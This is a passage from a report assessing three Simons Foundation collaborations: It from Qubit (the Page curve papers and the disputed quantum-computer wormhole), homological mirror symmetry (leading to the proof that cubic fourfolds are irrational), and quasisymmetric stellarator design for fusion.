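Within AdS/CFT, physicists already knew that information survives, because the system on the boundary obeys ordinary quantum mechanics. They still needed to explain where Hawking's reasoning goes wrong, and to derive the curve from gravity instead of a toy model. Penington (2019), in *Entanglement wedge reconstruction and the information paradox*, let the radiation drain into an outside reservoir, since it would otherwise bounce off the boundary and fall back into the hole. He then used a refined version of Ryu and Takayanagi's formula, which assigns each surface inside the space a total:

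S_gen = A/4G + S_bulk

Here A is the area of the surface and S_bulk is the entropy of the matter and radiation on one side of it. The entropy is the smallest total among surfaces for which a small shift leaves the total unchanged.

Penington found two such surfaces. One is empty, so it has no area, and its total is Hawking's S_rad, which keeps growing. The other lies slightly inside the horizon, and its total is roughly the black hole's A/4G, which falls as the hole shrinks. The empty surface has the smaller total until the Page time. After that the other surface does, so the entropy starts to fall, as Page had conjectured.

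The surface also determines which system encodes which part of the space. After the Page time, a large part of the interior lies on the reservoir's side, so the earlier radiation encodes it. A newly emitted particle still has its partner in the interior, as Hawking thought, but the earlier radiation now encodes that partner. When the new particle joins the earlier radiation, the radiation's total entropy goes down.

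So someone who threw a diary into the black hole after the Page time could in principle read it from the radiation after a short delay. Hayden and Preskill had conjectured this in 2007, using quantum information theory, after sharing an office at the Perimeter Institute in Canada.

Almheiri, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *The entropy of bulk quantum fields and the entanglement wedge*, independently found the same switch between surfaces and posted their paper at the same time. They used a model of gravity with one dimension of space and one of time, simple enough to solve in detail, and connected one side of a two-sided black hole to a cold bath. They could even calculate the delay for a small message:

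delay = (β/2π) log[(16/c)(S − S₀)]

In this formula β is the inverse temperature, c measures the amount of matter in the model, and S − S₀ is the black hole's entropy above its minimum.

Neither paper settled the question for real black holes. Penington assumed the entropy formula and worked entirely within AdS/CFT, whereas our universe more closely resembles de Sitter space, which has no comparable boundary. He also explained much more about when the information gets out than about how to decode it. Almheiri and colleagues pointed out that the usual approximate description still gives the wrong entropy when applied directly to the radiation in the bath, so that description must fail somewhere.

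### Who did the work, and who paid

Hayden was Penington's doctoral adviser. Of the four people who wrote the other paper, Donald Marolf was an investigator in the collaboration and Henry Maxfield participated in three of its projects. Almheiri and Netta Engelhardt were not among the 16 investigators.

Neither paper lists Simons funding. Penington acknowledged support from the US Air Force and the Department of Energy. The other team acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation, a ministry of the United Arab Emirates, the University of California, a Princeton initiative and a postdoctoral fellowship.

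The collaboration may still have helped. At the 2017 meeting, Hayden presented a theory of approximate error correction for the region behind a black hole's horizon, and Penington's argument depends on such approximations. Penington thanked Harlow, Maldacena and Susskind for discussions, and the other team thanked Harlow and Maldacena. But Susskind worked at Penington's university and Maldacena at Almheiri's institute, so most of these conversations could have happened without a grant. The collaboration's contribution is harder to identify here than that of the Many Electron Problem collaboration, whose name appears on its joint papers.

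### The wormhole on a chip

As the collaboration was ending, a small experiment attracted far more publicity than the Page curve. A wormhole is a tunnel through space-time, and the kind that connects two black holes normally closes before anything can cross it. Ping Gao, Daniel Jafferis and Aron Wall had shown that coupling the two ends can make it passable, and Maldacena explained a version of this at the 2017 meeting. In AdS/CFT, the crossing has an equivalent description without gravity, in which a qubit enters one of two entangled quantum systems and, after the coupling, turns up in the other.

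In November 2022 a team from Caltech, Harvard, MIT, Fermilab and Google reported in *Nature* that it had run this second description on Google's Sycamore processor. The team started from the SYK model, a toy model of interacting particles that physicists use to study quantum gravity, but even a small version was too complicated for the chip. According to *The Neverending Story of the Eternal Wormhole and the Noisy Sycamore* (Weinstein, 2023), the team replaced a model of 10 particles and 210 interaction terms with one of 7 particles and 5 terms that was supposed to keep the features relevant to gravity.

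Neither Jafferis nor the team's leader, Maria Spiropulu of Caltech, was an investigator in the collaboration. But Jafferis had spoken in its seminar series, and Google's *Making a Dual of a Traversable Wormhole with a Quantum Computer* (2022) introduced the physics under the heading "It from Qubit". The paper *Debating the Reliability and Robustness of the Learned Hamiltonian* (2023) cites a Google post called *Making a Traversable Wormhole with a Quantum Computer*, so Google may have toned down the title of its post.

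The press was less careful. *Quanta Magazine* ran the headline "Physicists Create a Wormhole Using a Quantum Computer" (*It's all wormholes*, 2022). In a *Quanta* video, Spiropulu said of the wormhole, "It opens, you really can go through," according to Horgan, in *physicists teleport bullshit through wormhole*. The Simons Foundation, which funded It from Qubit, also owns *Quanta*, the source of some of the most excited coverage, though the magazine is editorially independent, as a newsletter reposted by Scientist Pankaj (2025) makes clear. Fermilab's *Google’s quantum computer suggests that wormholes are real* (2022) shared a similar headline from another outlet.

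Aaronson objected in *Google's Sycamore chip* that nobody who simulates a black hole on an ordinary computer claims to have created one. The experiment used nine qubits, whose state takes only 2⁹ = 512 numbers to describe, so a laptop could simulate it easily. The team had already calculated what the circuit would do. Harlow, an investigator in the collaboration, thought the experiment taught physicists nothing new about quantum gravity but was exciting as a technical achievement.

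Other members were more enthusiastic. Preskill liked that one could describe the qubits in the language of gravity, and Susskind welcomed the prospect of using general relativity to analyse quantum phenomena, according to *quantum circuits in the new york times* (2022).

Harlow gave Aaronson one possible reason why a serious physicist would call a simulation a wormhole, without necessarily endorsing it. If two people far apart uploaded their minds into two entangled quantum computers that were both running the SYK model, they might experience jumping into the wormhole and meeting in the middle, though they could never send word of it outside faster than light. Aaronson replied that he would still call it "a simulated wormhole for simulated people".

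Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023) also raised a technical objection in *Comment on “Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor”*, arguing that the five-term model does not behave like the SYK model. All five terms commute, so the order in which they act makes no difference, and such systems are known to evolve very differently from the SYK model. The critics found that the five-term model does not thermalise, or settle into a disordered equilibrium, which a system that mimics a black hole should do.

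Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2023) replied in *Comment on “Comment on ‘Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor’”* that the model does thermalise at the moment of teleportation, and that their critics had looked at later times. They also added a term that does not commute with the others and found that teleportation still occurred.

That reply defends the gravitational interpretation of a brief period, but it does not answer Aaronson's objection. Even a member of the team told a reporter that the result was the "smallest, crummiest wormhole you can imagine", and Spiropulu, also on the team, agreed that it was crummy, according to *The New Yorker and the Publicity Stunt*.

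### The last meetings and after

A week after the announcement, Aaronson attended the collaboration's workshop in Princeton. The director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a medieval historian, gave an after-dinner speech comparing the experiment to the 1919 eclipse observations that supported general relativity. Aaronson reported that most of the It from Qubit community was "grinding its teeth". He did not blame the speaker, who had drawn reasonable conclusions from the press, or Jafferis, who had given a sober technical talk. But he feared that the affair would damage trust in science. Physicists who had spent years discussing wormholes with each other understood, as the public did not, how loosely they were using the word.

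The final annual meeting followed in New York on December 8 and 9. Aharonov's talk on how well classical computers can imitate noisy quantum ones caused the most discussion. Preskill spoke about how to learn the behaviour of quantum systems from measurements and, in his abstract, left any use in quantum gravity "for you to figure out". The Simons Foundation's *2022 Simons Collaboration on It from Qubit Annual Meeting* (2022) concluded that the collaboration had "seeded an entire community". This is the funder's account of its own project, so it needs some outside support.

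Earlier that year, in *Computer scientists crash the Solvay Conference*, Aaronson credited "the intellectual success of 'It from Qubit'" with getting string theorists and people in quantum information to work on the same technical questions. (He may have meant the research movement as much as the grant.) When he went to see Maldacena in 2004 about the computational complexity of black holes, the combination had seemed to come out of nowhere. The Solvay Conference has brought together leading physicists since 1911, and the 2022 meeting was apparently the first to include computer scientists.

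The two groups remained distinct, however. Aaronson wrote that he got a rough intuition for the Page curve calculations by questioning Engelhardt and others over coffee at Solvay, three years after the papers appeared. The physicists asked him to explain basic results in complexity theory. People in both groups had learned whom to ask and were comfortable asking, which may be a more realistic goal for a grant than making everyone expert in both fields.

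The collaboration held its last meeting at the Perimeter Institute from July 31 to August 4, 2023. In his speech there, Preskill said that most serious researchers in quantum gravity now knew the core concepts of quantum information. The collaboration had made less progress on its scientific questions. One question in the proposal was whether black holes have interiors, and eight years later Preskill still wanted to know what was inside. He also regretted that physicists could fully describe the gravity side of AdS/CFT only by referring to the boundary.

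The two communities have kept meeting since the grant ended. More than 200 scholars attended a three-day workshop in December 2023, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Qubit Workshop 2023 Examined Spacetime and Quantum Information*. That month, Cubitt also presented *Hamiltonian simulation meets holographic duality* (2023) at a Los Angeles workshop on error correction and quantum gravity. The Perimeter Institute announced a week-long conference on the two fields, *QIQG 2025* (2025), for June 2025.

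Some younger members have also built careers that span both fields. Michael Walter, a former fellow, became a professor of quantum information at Ruhr University Bochum. In 2022 he gave the review talk on quantum information and space-time at Strings, string theorists' main annual conference.

Conference attendance does not prove joint research, and nobody can say how close the fields would have become without the grant. Hayden and Preskill were working across them eight years before it began, and the debate over firewalls had already brought in many others. The grant most likely sped up a process already under way by paying for a generation of postdocs and giving their supervisors a reason to meet several times a year. Researchers from the two fields have kept meeting, even after the quarrel over the wormhole experiment. At a two-day event in May 2025, whose programme Raphael Bousso posted,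 the speakers on the first morning were Norman Yao, one of the experiment's critics, and Swingle, who talked about holographic entanglement in the laboratory.

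## Homological Mirror Symmetry: a named conjecture as the goal

In the same round as It from Qubit, the foundation chose a team with a much more definite goal. The members wanted to prove homological mirror symmetry "in full generality" and explore its applications, according to the Simons Foundation's *Homological Mirror Symmetry*. Maxim Kontsevich had proposed the conjecture in 1994. Tony Pantev of the University of Pennsylvania directed the collaboration, which ran from 2015 to 2022 and ended with the conjecture still unproved. Three years later, Pantev, Kontsevich and two colleagues used ideas from the same research to solve a famous problem in another part of geometry.

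### The conjecture

Symplectic geometry studies spaces in which one can measure the area of two-dimensional surfaces. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations describe, such as circles and ellipses. String theorists noticed that the spaces they worked with often came in pairs. The spaces in a pair look different, but the symplectic geometry of one gives the same physics as the algebraic geometry of the other.

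Mathematicians began to take mirror symmetry seriously in 1991, when physicists used it to count curves. Mathematicians already knew that a quintic threefold, a six-dimensional space defined by a degree-5 equation, contains 2,875 lines and 609,250 curves of degree two. The physicists correctly predicted that it contains 317,206,375 curves of degree three.

Kontsevich proposed an underlying reason in terms of categories. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them and a rule for combining the arrows. In the Fukaya category of a symplectic space, the objects are certain subspaces with half its dimension, and the arrows come from the points where they cross. In the derived category of an algebraic space, the objects are roughly vector bundles and the arrows are maps between them. Kontsevich conjectured that if X and Y are mirror spaces, then

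Fukaya category of X ≅ derived category of Y.

The simplest example is the torus, the surface of a doughnut, which can be made by gluing together opposite edges of a square. On the symplectic side, the objects include straight lines that close up on themselves. For example, three such lines pass through a corner of the square with slopes 0, 1 and 2. The first and second lines cross once, as do the second and third, but the first and third cross twice, at the corner and halfway along the bottom edge. So there is one basic arrow from the first line to the second, one from the second to the third, and two from the first to the third.

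To combine the two single arrows, one adds up the triangles with sides along the three lines, including triangles that wrap around the torus many times. A triangle of area a counts as e^(−a). If the torus has area A, there is one triangle of area An²/4 for every whole number n, whether positive, negative or zero. Triangles with even n contribute to the corner arrow, and those with odd n to the halfway arrow. The result is

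c₀ × (corner arrow) + c₁ × (halfway arrow),

where c₀ = Σ e^(−Am²) and c₁ = Σ e^(−A(m+½)²), summed over all whole numbers m. For a torus of area 4, c₀ is about 1.037 and c₁ about 0.736.

On the algebraic side, the torus corresponds to an elliptic curve and the three lines to line bundles of degree 0, 1 and 2. The arrows are theta functions, one of degree 1 and two of degree 2. The square of the degree-1 function is a combination of the two degree-2 functions. If the mirror curve has the right shape, the coefficients are c₀ and c₁, the same numbers obtained by adding up triangles on the torus.

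Kontsevich remarked in 1994 that theta functions could prove the conjecture for elliptic curves, according to doc.surf's *Homological mirror symmetry*. Alexander Polishchuk and Eric Zaslow later proved a version of this case. Higher-dimensional spaces are much harder because the triangles become curved surfaces that are difficult to count.

### Seven years on the conjecture

Ammerman reported in *Penn Mathematicians Win $10 Million Grant to Prove Homological Mirror Symmetry* that nearly 100 teams applied in that round and Pantev's was one of two to win a grant. The university described the award as $10 million over five years, with a possible $7.5 million for three more. The foundation's dates suggest a total of seven years instead of eight. Pantev thought the time was right because the ideas had "gestated enough" for the team to converge on a method. The team's experts came from three areas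 of mathematics, and each had already helped solve part of the problem.

The members included Kontsevich and Ron Donagi, Pantev's former doctoral adviser. Their partners were at Harvard, Brandeis, Columbia, Stony Brook, Miami, Berkeley and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) near Paris. The Simons Foundation's list of finished collaborations shows It from Qubit's investigators instead, evidently because of a copying error.

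In *Exploring a Deep Symmetry Among Unrelated Space-Times* (2016), the Simons Foundation called the goal "bold" and expected a proof to have a large and immediate effect on mathematics. The goal was also less precise than it sounds. Mirror symmetry is a collection of related ideas rather than a single definitive conjecture, according to CORDIS's *Homological mirror symmetry, Hodge theory, and symplectic topology*, a report on a separate European project. Even Kontsevich's version needs a definition of which spaces are mirrors and a construction of both categories for each space, so a proof "in full generality" would have to supply these too.

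Mathematicians had therefore been proving the conjecture one class of spaces at a time. Before the grant, Paul Seidel had proved it for quartic surfaces, and Nick Sheridan had proved it for similar spaces of higher dimension. During the grant years, Sheridan and Ivan Smith extended this to a larger class, the generalised Greene–Plesser mirrors. In 2021 Mohammed Abouzaid and Denis Auroux, both at partner universities, proved a version for hypersurfaces in spaces whose coordinates are never zero. They showed that the algebraic category fits inside the symplectic one.

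The broadest result so far came from the European project in 2024, after the grant had ended. Sheel Ganatra, Daniel Pomerleano and their colleagues proved the conjecture for Batyrev mirror pairs, which mathematicians construct from pairs of polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons. The next-largest class within reach, the Batyrev–Borisov pairs, was still open in August 2025. Kontsevich no longer seemed to expect a general proof soon. "It will be next-century mathematics," he said in Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Inspires a Brilliant, Baffling New Math Proof* (2025).

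### Which cubics have a simple recipe?

The later result concerns equations whose solutions all come from a simple formula. The circle x² + y² = 1 is an example. If

x = 2t/(1 + t²) and y = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²),

then every value of t gives a point on the circle, and every point except one comes from exactly one t. Mathematicians call a shape rational if it has such a one-to-one recipe, apart from some exceptional points. With complex numbers, any smooth shape that a single equation of degree 1 or 2 defines is rational.

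Whether a cubic equation defines a rational shape depends on the number of variables. Smooth cubics in two variables are elliptic curves, which are never rational. Alfred Clebsch showed in 1866 that cubics in three variables are usually rational, and Herbert Clemens and Phillip Griffiths showed in 1972 that those in four variables are not. Cubics in five variables define four-dimensional shapes called cubic fourfolds, some of which are rational. For example, a cubic fourfold is rational if it contains two planes that do not meet. A line normally meets a cubic in three points, so a line through one point on each plane meets the fourfold at one further point. Varying the points on the planes reaches almost all of the fourfold.

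*Birational Invariants from Hodge Structures and Quantum Multiplication* (Katzarkov, Kontsevich and colleagues, 2025) proves that a "very general" cubic fourfold is not rational. "Very general" means that any exceptions lie in a countable collection of special families, so a cubic fourfold with randomly chosen coefficients is almost certainly irrational.

Their proof splits a space into pieces called Hodge atoms. It starts with the space's cohomology, which records the space's holes and the subspaces that pass through it. Counts of the curves in the space determine an operator on the cohomology, and the operator's eigenvalues divide the cohomology into pieces. Each piece has a Hodge structure, which uses complex numbers to sort the piece's contents into types.

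The next step is to follow the atoms as the space changes. If a fourfold is rational, a chain of blow-ups and their reversals connects it to ordinary projective space. A blow-up replaces a smaller shape Z inside a space X with a larger one, and the atoms then simply add up:

atoms of the blow-up = atoms of X + (r − 1) × atoms of Z.

Here r, the dimension of X minus the dimension of Z, is at least 2. In a fourfold, Z can therefore only be a point, a curve or a surface, and every atom of a rational fourfold must also occur in a space of one of these kinds.

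The cohomology of a cubic fourfold has 27 dimensions. For a very general cubic fourfold, an earlier calculation by Alexander Givental splits it into one piece of dimension 24 and three of dimension 1. The large piece contains a type of class that cannot come from a point or a curve. This type could come from a surface, but any atom from a surface that contains it also has at least three independent Hodge classes: one from the whole surface, one from a point and one from a curve. The large piece has only two, and no part of it can have more if it splits further. An atom containing this type of class therefore cannot come from a surface either, so the cubic is irrational.

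Katzarkov and colleagues used mirror symmetry as a guide but not in the proof, so the proof holds whether or not Kontsevich's conjecture is true.

### Experts read the proof

The paper appeared in August 2025. Within days, the mathematician Ballard (2025) wrote on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean that the irrationality of cubic fourfolds was a major problem and that he was not worried about the paper's correctness. He thought a formal computer check was still a long way off.

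Others were more cautious. Kontsevich had announced the plan at a conference in Moscow in 2019, and some mathematicians had begun to doubt it when no proof followed. Few specialists in rationality knew the curve-counting methods from string theory. Reading groups formed in Paris, Beijing, South Korea and elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, participants in one group, co-organised by Shaoyun Bai of MIT, still felt lost about major details after eleven 90-minute sessions. Brendan Hassett, who had directed the collaboration on arithmetic geometry, compared the situation to Grigori Perelman's 2003 proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians fully accepted only after others had reproduced it by more familiar methods.

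The reading groups soon led to new results. Guéré (2026), in *On the irrationality of cubic fourfolds*, a project that began in the Paris group, outlined the main argument again and extended it. *An atomic criterion for irrationality without quantum computations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about cubics without calculating the atoms, and covers a family of fourfolds that the earlier work had not. By October 2026, *Irrational families of Fano weighted complete intersection fourfolds* (2026) had used a related method to prove that every smooth member of certain families is irrational. These papers build on the same theory, so they do not independently prove all of it, but writing them required understanding the argument well enough to change it.

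The method also bears on which cubics are rational. Hassett described special families in which part of the cubic's cohomology matches that of a K3 surface, and mathematicians conjectured that a cubic is rational exactly when there is such a match. Guéré (2026), in *Integral Hodge structures and atoms of fourfolds*, proved that every rational cubic fourfold has such a match. An OpenAI preprint argues that the converse is false because most cubics in many of Hassett's families are irrational. Guéré derived the preprint's new invariant from the theory of atoms, but had not been able to follow all of the remaining argument.

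### Did the grant end too soon?

The proof appeared about three years after the collaboration ended. This timing gives some support to two interpretations. The seven-year limit may have ended funding before the main result, or the grant may have already provided enough support for the proof to be finished without more money.

Ludmil Katzarkov of the University of Miami first suggested in 2002, well over a decade before the Simons grant began, that mirror symmetry might help with rationality. The question was also among the aims of an earlier National Science Foundation (NSF) project that Katzarkov and Kontsevich shared with three other mathematicians, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

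But Kontsevich had long preferred to work on the wider programme. He changed his mind in 2018, after working with Katzarkov and Pantev on a related problem. He then saw how to use a fourfold's own curves instead of those of its mirror. Tony Yue Yu joined later, and during the pandemic the four worked out how to split a fourfold into atoms. Much of this work took place during the grant period, and the collaboration's stated goal included exploring applications.

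They still lacked a formula for how the atoms change under a blow-up. Hiroshi Iritani of Kyoto University, who had heard Kontsevich's Moscow lecture, proved one in July 2023. Kontsevich had not known Iritani was working on it. The four then spent two years sharpening the formula and completing the proof, after the collaboration's listed end date.

In their acknowledgements, Katzarkov and Pantev both credit awards from the Simons Collaboration, without saying which years these covered. Katzarkov, Pantev and Yu also had NSF grants, which they appear to have applied for in about 2022 or 2023, judging by the grant numbers. Katzarkov had two other Simons Foundation awards and Bulgarian funding, including a contract dated December 2024. He and Kontsevich also thank a private donor, Jeffrey Fuqua, for years of support.

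The authors therefore needed money after 2022, and they found it elsewhere. A missing formula held them up until Iritani, who was not on the team, supplied it, and there is no sign that the end of the grant delayed them. More Simons money might have brought the proof forward, but it is hard to see how it would have produced the formula sooner. The grant most likely helped by supporting Katzarkov, Kontsevich and Pantev while they agreed on a plan, though they already knew each other and might have agreed on one anyway.

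The limit did little harm here because the mathematicians were established and could turn to other funders. A team without other funding might have had to stop in 2022, when only the plan and half of the proof were done.

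## Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy: theory with an engineering use

The Simons Collaboration on Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy looked for magnetic fields that would hold a hot plasma inside a fusion device. Unlike Pantev's collaboration, which needed a complete proof, it could accept an approximation, because a field very close to the ideal works almost as well. In 2021 two members found fields more than ten times closer to the ideal than those in earlier designs. Companies and university laboratories have since used the collaboration's designs and software.

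### Why particles leak

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei. On Earth this takes temperatures of about 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma would lose its heat if it touched a wall, so physicists hold it in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Charged particles spiral along the field lines but also drift slowly across them. Designers counter the drift by twisting the lines so that they wind around the ring the short way as well as the long way.

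In a tokamak, the leading design, an electric current in the plasma supplies part of the field and creates the twist. The device looks the same all the way around, which helps to confine particles, but the current is hard to sustain and can become unstable. A stellarator gets its twist mostly from external coils with complicated shapes. It can in principle run continuously, but it lacks the tokamak's symmetry. Some of its particles are trapped and bounce between regions of strong field instead of travelling around the ring. If the field is badly shaped, these particles gradually drift out. They include alpha particles, the energetic helium nuclei from fusion that should keep the plasma hot.

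The remedy uses Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry to a conserved quantity. A tokamak's symmetry conserves a form of angular momentum, which keeps each particle close to the surface where it started. Theorists, notably Allen Boozer, realised in the 1980s that symmetry in the field's strength is enough, even if its direction is not symmetric. James Meiss, one of the collaboration's mathematicians, explained the idea this way in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Dr. Meiss Collaborates on Researching Nuclear Fusion Power*.

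This property is called quasisymmetry. Suppose the field lines lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion stretched into a ring. Two angles give a position on each surface, θ the short way round and φ the long way, in a special coordinate system that Boozer devised. The field is quasisymmetric if its strength B depends on only one combination of the angles:

B = B(s, Mθ − Nφ)

Here s labels the surface, and M and N are fixed whole numbers. If N is zero, the strength does not depend on φ, and the field is quasi-axisymmetric. A strength of 1 + 0.1 cos θ tesla meets this condition, but adding 0.01 cos φ would break the symmetry. If neither number is zero, the strength stays constant along lines that spiral around the ring, and the field is quasi-helical.

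### The team and its software

The collaboration began on September 1, 2018, according to Australian National University's *Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy*. Its funding ended in August 2025, after the full seven years. Amitava Bhattacharjee, a plasma physicist at Princeton, was the founding director, and David Bindel, a computer scientist and mathematician at Cornell, later took over. The ten initial investigators worked at ten institutions in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The grant was the usual $2 million a year for the first four years. In *Fusion energy and hidden symmetries* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics expected this to pay for eight extra scientists.

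The project was unusually practical for the foundation, which wanted the application to be clear from the project's title, according to Columbia University's *Stellarator Group Receives $2M Simons Mathematical and Physical Sciences Award* (2019). The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy* (2018) lists a modern optimisation code and "a few optimal designs" for experiments among the project's goals.

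As in It from Qubit, the members first had to learn to talk to each other. Bindel recalled that when a mathematician asked what a term meant, two plasma physicists would start arguing about the answer, and the mathematicians still wouldn't understand it. Three members began a dictionary of terms that grew into a textbook, which several universities now use in graduate courses, according to the Simons Foundation's *Bringing the Power of the Sun to Earth* (2026). Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland, who became deputy director, said the physicists had known only "a couple of the easy tricks" of optimisation.

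The members put their methods into a shared program, SIMSOPT, which adjusts the shape of a plasma or its coils to improve whatever quantities the user chooses. *Update on the simsopt stellarator optimization framework* (Landreman, 2021) lists contributors from eight institutions. The code is free, and users can add a new goal without rewriting the core of the program. SIMSOPT's documentation lists competing programs, including STELLOPT and DESC. Developers were still updating SIMSOPT in June 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

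### How close to perfect?

Physicists had designed roughly quasisymmetric fields since the 1980s, and a team in Wisconsin had built a device with such a field, called HSX, but all these fields deviated substantially from exact quasisymmetry. Many theorists suspected that only a field with a tokamak's full symmetry could be perfectly quasisymmetric throughout a volume, though nobody had proved it. In *Magnetic fields with precise quasisymmetry for plasma confinement*, Landreman and Paul (2021) set the other design requirements aside and asked how close to perfect quasisymmetry a field without that full symmetry could get.

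They varied the shape of the plasma's outer surface and left out the coils. For each candidate shape they computed the field inside, and they used SIMSOPT to find changes that reduced a single number. For the quasi-axisymmetric design it was

f = f_QS + (A − 6)² + (ῑ − 0.42)²

The first term measures how far the field departs from quasisymmetry. On a quasisymmetric surface, the rates at which the field strength changes across and along the field lines have a fixed ratio, once both are suitably weighted. Landreman and Paul squared the departures from this rule, averaged them over each of 11 surfaces and added up the results, so the term is zero for a perfectly quasisymmetric field.

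The other terms exclude trivial solutions. A is the aspect ratio, the radius of the ring divided by the radius of the tube. Without this term, the search could reduce the error towards zero just by making the ring ever thinner. The average twist, ῑ, is the number of turns a field line makes the short way around the ring for each turn the long way. Without a target for it, the search could return a plain symmetric ring, which has no twist unless a current flows through the plasma.

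In the resulting field, scaled to 1 tesla, no component that broke the symmetry exceeded about 50 microtesla, or 0.005%. That is about as strong as the Earth's magnetic field, which would disturb a real device anyway. In *Quasisymmetric Stellarators*, a commentary for the American Physical Society, Linjin Zheng called the result a breakthrough and put the improvement at more than tenfold. The quasi-helical design also had less than a tenth of the error of any earlier design at the plasma's edge.

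The comparison somewhat favours the new quasi-axisymmetric design, because good symmetry is easier to achieve at its aspect ratio of 6.0 than at the earlier designs' 2.6 to 4.5. The designers of the earlier ones had also optimised for other things, such as stability. The quasi-helical comparison is fairer on aspect ratio, because the new design's 8.0 falls within the earlier range.

Landreman and Paul also simulated 5,000 alpha particles in each design, scaled to the size of a reactor, for a fifth of a second, about the time an alpha particle takes to slow down and give its energy to the plasma. Many of the older designs lost about a quarter of the particles, and the quasi-helical design lost none. The most symmetric design, the quasi-axisymmetric one, still lost a few because its trapped particles swing further from their starting surface. The swings are about four times as wide as in the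 quasi-helical design, according to the slides for a University of Maryland talk, *Precise quasisymmetry* (2021). A variant with an extra stability requirement had slightly worse symmetry but lost no particles, so the symmetry error was a good but imperfect guide to confinement.

The paper acknowledges only one grant, from the Simons Foundation, and the work used the collaboration's software. Its connection to the grant is much clearer than that of the Page curve papers.

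### Adding coils and pressure

The 2021 fields had no plasma pressure and no coils to produce them. The United States had cancelled NCSX, an earlier quasisymmetric experiment, after its costs rose, mostly because of complex coils and tight tolerances.

In *Precise stellarator quasi-symmetry can be achieved with electromagnetic coils*, Wechsung, Landreman and colleagues (2022) designed sets of 16 coils for the two quasi-axisymmetric fields. Each set used four different coil shapes, repeated by symmetry. For a ring with a radius of 1 metre, increasing the combined length of the four shapes from 18 to 24 metres reduced the largest mismatch with one target field about twentyfold. The best set lost only 0.04% of the simulated alpha particles.

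These calculations treated each coil as an infinitely thin wire in exactly the right place. When Wechsung, Giuliani and colleagues (2022) added random manufacturing errors, even fairly small ones noticeably worsened performance. Allowing for such errors during design brought only minor improvements.

Plasma pressure causes a different problem by driving a current, called the bootstrap current, that changes the field. Calculating this current in a stellarator usually takes too long to repeat for every candidate shape. In *Optimization of quasisymmetric stellarators with self-consistent bootstrap current and energetic particle confinement*, Landreman, Buller and Drevlak (2022) used a quick tokamak formula instead. This works because the equations for the current in a quasisymmetric field are the same as in a tokamak after a few substitutions, mainly replacing the twist ι with ι − N. They found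 designs with realistic pressure that still confined alpha particles very well.

Designers had usually chosen the plasma's shape first and then looked for coils to match, which risked choosing a shape that no practical coils could produce. Several members worked to combine the two steps. In *Direct stellarator coil optimization for nested magnetic surfaces with precise quasi-symmetry* (2022), Giuliani, Wechsung and colleagues adjusted the coils directly to improve the symmetry of the magnetic field.

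*Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (Gil, Fu and Kaptanoglu, 2026) presents a method that starts from a plain ring with circular coils and designs a plasma and its coils in one run. The method finds the best coils for each candidate plasma within fixed engineering limits, and it automatically sets the 15 to 20 weights that designers had usually tuned by hand. One of the resulting designs, which exists only in simulation, is comparable to a reactor-sized NCSX but uses 18 coils instead of 78. Alan Kaptanoglu had been a member of the collaboration.

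The methods have also spread to China. Caoxiang Zhu, who contributed to SIMSOPT while at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, now works in Hefei. *Quasi-single-stage optimization for advanced stellarators* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), also from Hefei, describes a related way to account for coils while shaping the plasma.

### Laboratories and companies

Three small experiments, including the Columbia Stellarator eXperiment and EPOS, are using the collaboration's tools or designs. The Columbia device is to have only four main coils, two of them reused from an older device. Its designers found it impractical to choose the plasma first with so few coils, so they optimised the plasma and coils together. EPOS, in Munich, is meant to confine electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons. Its leader, Eve Stenson, called the collaboration and SIMSOPT "instrumental" in the abstract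 of a talk at the *2025 Simons Collaboration on Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy Annual Meeting*.

EPOS also gives up some symmetry so that it can be built. *Designing A Buildable Optimized Stellarator to Confine Electron-Positron Plasmas* (2026) reports that the symmetry improves as coils are added, up to six or seven for each half of the field's repeating pattern. But on a ring with a radius of only 16 centimetres, six coils per half would be too cumbersome, so the team chose 11 for the whole pattern.

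The third experiment, STAR_Lite, is at Hampton University in Virginia. The team started from a design in QUASR, the collaboration's database of stellarators, and reduced the number of coil shapes from three to two, according to *STAR_Lite* (2026). The Simons Foundation is paying for this project separately, so it has funded both the theory and a device based on it.

At least three companies have links to the collaboration:

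- Proxima Fusion uses a stellarator design by one of the collaboration's graduate students, according to the Simons Foundation.
- Thea Energy plans to produce a quasi-axisymmetric field with flat coils, which should be easier to make. The first author of Kruger, Gates and colleagues (2024), *Optimization of the Planar Coil Stellarator*, is T.G. Kruger, evidently the Thomas Kruger whom Landreman had listed as a SIMSOPT contributor at Wisconsin.
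- Type One Energy employs Aaron Bader, another Wisconsin contributor, whom the American Physical Society's *Mini-Conference* lists under both the university and the company. In 2026 the company presented the physics design of a pilot power plant, Infinity Two, at the Sherwood fusion theory conference.

Kruger and Bader may never have received money from the grant. Wisconsin was not one of the ten main institutions, and Landreman said SIMSOPT drew on the expertise of the team and its friends.

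The foundation does not seem to have paid for the commercial work. Thea Energy funded its own coil study, and investors presumably cover most of the costs at the other two companies. Public money had also supported the theory, through grants to Landreman's group from the US Department of Energy and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, according to the University of Maryland's *Research*.

Some companies would probably be building stellarators without the collaboration. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a far larger machine that draws on earlier work by Boozer and Jürgen Nührenberg, was already producing promising results in 2018. The Simons Foundation's *Annual Report 2024 Edition* (2025) claims only that the collaboration "contributed to renewed interest in stellarators", which seems fair. The grant's clearest practical contributions are free software, a large stock of designs, and people who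 know how to use both. No stellarator has yet produced more energy than it consumes. Bhattacharjee, who joked that he had drunk "the fusion Kool-Aid", expects one to do so within 10 to 12 years.

### Why this problem had a number

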